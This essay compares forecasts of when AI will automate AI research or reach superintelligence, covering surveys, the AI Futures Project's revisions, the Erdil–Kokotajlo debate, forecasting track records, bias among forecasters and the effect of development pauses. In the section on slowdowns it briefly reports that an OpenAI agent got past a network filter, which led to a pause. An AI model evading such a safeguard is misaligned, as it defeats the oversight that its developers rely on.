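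Some of the numbers come from large groups. In December 2024, the research group AI Impacts surveyed more than 1,000 researchers who had published at top AI conferences. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) reports their answer to a question about mathematics. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) gives the views of AI experts and of superforecasters, people with unusually good records at predicting world events. Metaculus, a public website, combines its users' predictions.

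Other numbers come from a few people who follow AI closely. Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project revised their forecasts on 10 November 2026. Paul Christiano gave his estimate in *Paul Christiano* (2026), an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. Daniel Kokotajlo, who runs the AI Futures Project, and Ege Erdil, a Google DeepMind researcher, compared their estimates in Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026).

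| Who | Asked or published | Event | Condition | Median or probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts' survey | December 2024 | AI solves a famous open mathematics problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem | None reported | About 2054 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | April to May 2026 | Most panellists agree that AI beats the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | None reported | 80% before 2100 |
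| Same experts | April to May 2026 | Same event | It happens before 2100 | 2050 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | April to May 2026 | Same event | It happens before 2100 | 2047 |
| Metaculus, about 1,800 people | 26 July 2026 | "Weakly general AI" | None reported | August 2028 |
| Metaculus, about 1,900 people | 26 July 2026 | First "general AI system" | None reported | October 2032 |
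| AI Futures Project | 10 November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) | No substantial deliberate slowdown | Likely in 2027 |
| AI Futures Project | 10 November 2026 | Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) before 2028 | No substantial deliberate slowdown | 35% to 65% |
| Christiano | 16 November 2026 | Superintelligence within a year | Development doesn't slow | About 1 in 3 |
| Kokotajlo | 27 November 2026 | An intelligence explosion before 2029 that makes AI more competent than any human expert | No substantial slowdown | Over 50% |
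| Erdil | 27 November 2026 | Same event | None stated | About 20% |
| Erdil | 27 November 2026 | Full automation | None stated | 2040 |

### Different events, asked at different times

SAR concerns one occupation, AI research. The later Metaculus question covers much more. It requires a system that could assemble a model car from written instructions, so an AI that did every office job but couldn't control a robot wouldn't meet its criteria.

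Under the Forecasting Research Institute's definition, an AI that beat the 90th-percentile professional in 99 occupations out of 100 would not qualify. Most of the panel would also have to agree that an AI had met the standard. TED-AI requires better performance than the top experts, but only at "virtually all" tasks, so an AI could fall short in one occupation and still qualify.

Small changes in wording can move the answers by decades. In its 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers, AI Impacts asked some when machines could do every *task* better and more cheaply than people, and asked others the same about every *occupation*. The combined medians were 2047 for tasks and 2116 for occupations. An occupation is roughly a bundle of tasks, so the two dates should be close. The 69-year gap suggests that many respondents had no settled opinion and reacted to the phrasing.

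Conditions are just as easy to overlook. The Forecasting Research Institute's 2050 assumes that AGI arrives before 2100, to which the experts gave 80%. Their unconditional probability for 2050 is therefore about 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%, and the year in which it reaches 50% must be later. (This is approximate, because it multiplies medians of different answers.)

Different definitions don't fully explain the gap between these forecasts. Christiano gives a one-in-three chance of AI "much better than humans at almost everything" by November 2027. The panel gave about a 40% chance by 2050 of AI reaching the 90th percentile, a much lower level of performance. Some of the gap may come from the panel requiring AI to reach its threshold in every occupation, but most of it looks like a real disagreement about how fast AI will improve.

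The dates of the answers matter too. All three large groups answered before METR's assessment of Anthropic, and AI Impacts' respondents answered before any of the 2025 reasoning models. METR wrote in *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (August 2025) that agents might match human researchers on months-long projects in under a decade if trends held. A year later, Hinton, Bengio and others mentioned mid-2028 in their joint paper. These statements are compatible, but people who had seen only the first would reasonably have given later dates.

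In a survey published by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence in March 2025, 76% of respondents doubted that scaling up current approaches would produce AGI. The best model then had a time horizon of about an hour. The survey doesn't measure what researchers think after nearly two more years of reinforcement learning on checkable tasks, and respondents may not have had that kind of training in mind when they answered about "scaling".

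### The AI Futures Project's update

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project was mainly forecasting when the Automated Coder would arrive, an AI so good that the leading AI company would rather lose its human programmers than stop using AI for coding. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) preferred a method based on uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. An uplift of 1 means no help, so they subtracted 1 and assumed that the remainder would keep doubling.

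Kokotajlo's median estimates were an uplift of 2 at the time, an uplift of 20 for the Automated Coder, and a doubling time of five months for the uplift minus 1. That quantity has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes log₂ 19, or about 4.2, doublings. This takes 21 months, so the simple model gives May 2028. The inputs are very uncertain, however. A METR study found an uplift of 1.04 to 1.2, which METR considered too low, while Anthropic's employees estimated theirs at about 4.

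| Uplift in August 2026 | Date if the remainder doubles every 3.5 months | Date if it doubles every 5 months |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | July 2028 | May 2029 |
| 2 | November 2027 | May 2028 |
| 4 | May 2027 | September 2027 |

The same formula gives dates up to two years apart, depending on the estimates used for present uplift and doubling time. The overall forecasts, which also used time horizons and revenue, differed even more. Kokotajlo's median was November 2027, Brendan Halstead's was January 2029 and Eli Lifland's was January 2030. Lifland's central 80% range ran from June 2027 to October 2070.

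By November all the authors thought the more demanding milestone, SAR, would probably arrive in 2027. Mowshowitz quotes Lifland as saying that his median for SAR had moved from about 2030 to 2027. The authors name METR's assessment as the biggest reason, and they used several methods to estimate a date from it.

| Method | Date for SAR |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in "research taste", the skill of choosing good experiments, in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
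| Extend employees' own estimates of their uplift exponentially | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in uplift per point on the Epoch Capabilities Index | July or December 2027 |
| Use Tom Davidson's simple model of an intelligence explosion | Some time in 2027 |
| Run the project's full model and keep only the runs that match METR's finding | February 2027 |

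Most of these dates fall within about a year of each other, which makes them look more certain than they are. Much of the data comes from Anthropic, so if its employees overestimate how much AI helps them, or its models' recent scores are unusually high, several methods will be wrong together. Davidson's model also assumes that an intelligence explosion happens, which is disputed.

The last method involves running a forecasting model many times with different assumptions. Lifland and colleagues kept the runs in which AI made progress 1.7 times as fast by November 2026, their reading of METR's result. But in August, even Kokotajlo's version, the most aggressive of the three, had given an acceleration that large a probability of less than 4%. The date of February 2027 therefore comes from runs at the extreme of the model's range. When they also required progress to be 1.2 times as fast in May,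 the dates moved later, because a slower rise to 1.7 suggests slower growth afterwards.

Publishing that 4% was admirably honest. It could mean that the model was too cautious and its forecast dates should be earlier, or that the measurement may be too high. Suppose someone gives a large acceleration a 4% chance, then reads a report that is ten times as likely to appear if the acceleration is real as if it isn't. Her probability should rise to 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.96), or about 29%. That is a large increase, but she should still think the acceleration is probably smaller than reported.

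The 4% figure could also be wrong because the model is flawed. The authors looked for reasons their model had gone wrong and tested changes to it, but reached no strong conclusions. They wrote the update quickly because they considered the subject urgent, and warned that it might contain errors.

According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), eight days later OpenAI released richer data than METR had been able to publish about Anthropic, and found only a small increase in its own rate of progress on a similar measure. This weakens the case for an industry-wide acceleration. It weakens the forecast itself less, because only one company has to build a SAR, but it raises the chance that something about Anthropic or its index explains the earlier result.

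Mowshowitz, who generally agrees with the move towards earlier dates, puts the probability of SAR in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He would be surprised but not shocked if nobody slowed down and AI was still not close to SAR by the end of 2028. He also complains that forecasters treated METR's report as a revelation when the companies had been describing the same trend for months.

### Erdil and Kokotajlo

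Erdil and Kokotajlo disagree mostly about what Erdil calls a "software-only singularity". In this scenario, AI keeps speeding up its own development without more chips or real-world data, and brings perhaps ten years of progress in six months. In the conversation, Erdil gives this a 10% to 20% chance over the next three years because he thinks the evidence doesn't support higher confidence.

Patel introduces Erdil as giving a probability of around 20% before 2029. That deadline is about two years away, so Erdil's spoken answer is slightly lower than Patel's summary implies.

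Economists have found some support for his caution. According to Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, Luis Garicano and Alex Imas calculate that each unit of AI progress has cost more than the last, and that AI research ideas are probably getting harder to find. A loop that depends on getting ever more ideas from the same chips would have to overcome both trends.

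Kokotajlo thinks it is slightly more likely than not that AI will fully automate AI research in 2027, though he says it could take until 2028 or 2029. Once that happens, he expects progress to accelerate, probably by a lot. He thinks the faster research will quickly remove AI's other weaknesses, such as needing so much data to learn something, and so produce systems that can learn from any kind of experience.

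His probability of over 50% requires more confidence than it may seem to. It is the chance that AI automates research soon enough, multiplied by the chance that an explosion then follows in time. If both chances were 55%, the product would be only 30%. They have to average about 71% for the product to reach 50%.

Patel expects superintelligence by 2030. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), he argues that AI research is a checkable task, much like mathematics. A program can measure how well a model predicts unseen text, how quickly it masters a new video game, or whether a model trained only on texts from before 1700 can work out general relativity. Methods that improve such scores tend to help with other tasks. The transformer, the network design behind today's language models, was first used to translate text but also works for images.

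Cindy Wu, whose objection Patel discusses, replies that most of the work is choosing a measure that nobody can game. On the data side, Patel and Jerry Han, a student at Princeton, compared training data and network designs from 2019 to 2026 and found that better data explained more of the progress in pretraining than better network designs did. The data improved mainly through filtering and the use of synthetic data, which AI researchers can produce without expertise in other subjects. This gives some support to the view that AI will automate the process. But the finding covers only pretraining, and it doesn't show that better predictions of text will make AI good at running a hospital.

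Erdil's 20% and Kokotajlo's 50% are closer than the two forecasters' reputations suggest. In odds, these are one to four and one to one, so a single piece of evidence four times as likely under Kokotajlo's view as under Erdil's would move a person from 20% to 50%. They also agree that even a 20% chance requires a serious plan.

Kokotajlo expects superintelligence in 2027. For the same year, Erdil expects AI that can beat any video game on Steam, a large online games shop, and robots that do simple physical tasks, such as folding laundry, at about human speed. If robots can do those tasks by the end of 2027 but human researchers still choose which experiments to run, Erdil will look much better calibrated than Kokotajlo.

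### Dates that came too early

In 1965, I. J. Good expected an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century, and the economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. Both were wrong by decades. According to Noahpinion, the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge expected the singularity between 2005 and 2030, a period that ends in four years.

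Simon's other forecasts show how someone can be right about the direction and badly wrong about the date. In 1958 he and Allen Newell predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took 39. They also predicted that a computer would discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem within ten years. Mathematicians can argue about when that happened, but it hadn't happened by 1968.

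These failures are a good reason to be suspicious when someone clever says that general AI is close, but they are a poor basis for a precise probability because people remember the most embarrassing predictions and forget the cautious ones. Simon and Newell had working programs to extrapolate from, but these only proved theorems in elementary logic and solved puzzles, a far narrower range of work than today's models can do.

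The AI Futures Project has revised its dates in both directions. In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) described a scenario in which AI automates AI research during 2027. They later added a note that 2027 had been their single most likely year and that their medians were somewhat later. The most likely year can be earlier than the median when a forecast has a long tail of later dates. A person might give 2027 a higher chance than any other year and still think the event will probably happen after 2030.

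In December 2025, AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put full automation of coding about three to five years later than the previous model had, and The Independent's *AI 'could be last technology humanity ever builds'* reported a new date of 2034 for superintelligence. The project had become less optimistic about how much AI would speed up research before it could do all the coding. Eleven months later, METR estimated a larger speedup than the project had expected.

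Forecasters are right to revise their dates when the evidence changes, and those who never do deserve less trust. But if one report can move the dates by three years, another may do the same.

### Dates that came too late

Recent forecasts of test scores have mostly been too low. Respondents to AI Impacts' survey expected AI to take until about 2054 to solve a problem such as the Riemann hypothesis. Claude, guided by Levent Alpöge, proved the hypothesis in November 2026.

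Todd compared forecasts from the past 18 months with the results. He could include his own because he had joined the Forecasting Research Institute's panel in August 2025.

| Measure | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
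| 80% time horizon | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| Work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |

On both benchmarks, Todd's forecasts were higher than most people's but still far too low. He found that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, while AI experts underestimated it somewhat less. Company leaders were a little too optimistic. What they said would happen in six months usually took six to 18 months.

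One cause of the errors is extrapolating benchmark scores in a straight line. Scores tend to follow an S-curve, on which the odds of solving a problem grow by a constant factor in each period. If a score rises from 2% to 4% in one period, a straight line gives 14% after five more. If the odds keep doubling, the score will be about 57%. Todd says he made this mistake. He also assumed that the faster trend since 2024 would partly fade, and it didn't.

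Ajeya Cotra of METR published predictions for 2026 on 14 January. By early March, she thought her forecasts for software engineering were much too conservative (Clark, 2026, *Import AI 448*).

The errors in these late dates and the early ones don't cancel out, because the forecasts were about different things. Good and Simon predicted machines that could do everything, while Todd scored predictions mostly about benchmarks and sales. Forecasters can underestimate how fast AI improves at tests and still expect it to do all cognitive work too soon. According to Todd, most of them correctly expected little effect on GDP and employment by now. The record therefore provides the most evidence about the first premise and the least about the third, on which few forecasts have resolved.

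*AI 2027* is unusual because it made detailed predictions about both technology and its effects. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measured progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace. They raised this estimate to about 75% in July and put it at 70% to 90% in August.

They also applied the 65% pace to the scenario's dates. The scenario began in April 2025 and placed the rise from automated coding to superintelligence in 2027, 21 to 33 months later. At 65% of that pace, the same events would take 32 to 51 months and run from late 2027 to mid-2029. The scenario, which many people called absurd, was therefore about a year late by its authors' measures. They graded their own work, so the exact percentage deserves some caution. Naam argues that the scenario greatly overestimates the length of real research tasks that AI can handle.

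Kokotajlo also published *What 2026 Looks Like* in 2021, which forecast that text predictors would become chatbots, then write notes to themselves, then act as agents. It also forecast that the largest training run of 2024 would use around 5 × 10²⁵ operations. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, finds that the technical predictions held up but most of those about politics and culture didn't. Nardo warns that politics will increasingly determine what happens with AI, so past success may be a worse guide to future accuracy.

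### Who makes the forecasts

The Business Times' *The end might be nigh. Here, have some Anthropic shares* (2026) points out that the people issuing warnings could be badly wrong, exaggerating for relevance or funding, or right. Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November and rose 17% above the offer price. A company selling shares benefits if investors believe its technology will soon be able to do almost anything.

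Christiano's and Kokotajlo's forecasts are harder to explain that way, since both want companies to slow down. Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign an agreement not to criticise it, although this could have cost him his shares. But he does have a reputation to protect, and a group that warns of an emergency gets more attention from donors and readers. Erdil's forecast goes against his financial interests. He co-founded Mechanize, which aims to automate all work, and would presumably attract more money by saying that this is close.

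Erdil's forecast has also moved earlier. In a previous interview with Patel, he and his co-founder Tamay Besiroglu discussed why AGI would take another three decades. His median for full automation is now 2040. AGI and full automation may not be the same event, but Erdil is a well-known sceptic, and many researchers would have considered 2040 early a few years ago.

Selection may bias the forecasts more than money does. People who think superintelligence is near are more likely to spend their careers predicting it, and they read and talk to one another. Mother Jones reports that Cotra and Christiano are married and that METR's staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. During METR's assessment, Anthropic offered a job to one co-author, who declined it. METR has since changed its rules so that anyone who receives such an offer must withdraw from the work. None of METR's staff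 held Anthropic shares at the time, but METR still needs the company's permission for any access.

This reduces the number of independent opinions, but it doesn't show that METR's result is wrong. If ten forecasters' errors had a correlation of 0.8, their average would be about as informative as 1.2 independent forecasts (10 / (1 + 9 × 0.8)). The 0.8 is invented, but several of November's most alarming predictions drew on the same assessment, and Anthropic redacted the best evidence in it.

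Large surveys have more varied respondents, but many of them study subjects other than the future of AI and answer quickly, as the gap between 2047 and 2116 suggests. The Forecasting Research Institute has said that its median expert seems to substantially underestimate progress, based on recent benchmark results. It seems best to give the closely involved forecasters more weight on what AI can do next year, where their record is better, and less on how far its abilities will spread.

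### What happens if developers slow down

The earliest forecasts in the table apply only if nobody deliberately slows development. Suppose a forecaster gives SAR a 50% chance in 2027 without a slowdown. If she thinks a serious slowdown has a 30% chance and would cut the probability to 5%, her overall figure is 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.05, or 36.5%.

Developers have already paused some work. In August 2026 OpenAI paused one kind of reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks and held back its largest planned run until 28 August, as it described in *Path to Astra*. Anthropic said on 31 August that it had stopped outside tests of its models' hacking ability and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. In late September OpenAI paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models after an agent got past a network filter. It also shelved the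 planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, according to Reuters.

These pauses probably delayed progress by weeks rather than years. Anthropic's pause fell within the period when METR found unusually fast progress. Mowshowitz's *AI #197* reports that OpenAI had a newer frontier model, GPT-6.2 Astra, by early December. Cancelling a release doesn't necessarily slow research, because a company can keep using the model internally.

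A delay on every new model would have a larger effect. Examples are Anthropic's 14-day wait and the 60 to 90 days that Dario Amodei wants Congress to require. Suppose SAR is six model generations away, each generation takes 60 days, and no useful work happens during the wait.

| Wait before each generation | Length of one generation | SAR, counting from 1 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60 days | November 2027 |
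| 14 days | 74 days | February 2028 |
| 60 days | 120 days | November 2028 |
| 90 days | 150 days | May 2029 |

The real delays would be shorter, since people and older models could continue the research in the meantime. On these assumptions, SAR would still arrive well before the end of 2030, even with the longest wait. To delay it beyond that date, governments would have to subject every company capable of building one to much longer waits, a limit on computing power or an outright ban.

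Support for some kind of slowdown has grown quickly. In September, Amodei called for the industry to pace its progress, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed. Lifland and colleagues want an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. Christiano wants companies to slow down now, until they have the security and risk management they would need to stop later. Erdil thinks it is too early to pause. President Trump has said that the United States is "not going to be putting on brakes". Whether he changes his mind is the sort of political question on which Nardo finds AI forecasters weakest.

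A slowdown would also make the forecasts harder to judge. If companies paused for six months and no SAR appeared in 2027, Kokotajlo could say that the pause had prevented it, and Erdil could say that it would not have appeared anyway. The AI Futures Project could avoid much of that argument by stating now how long a pause must last to count as "substantial".
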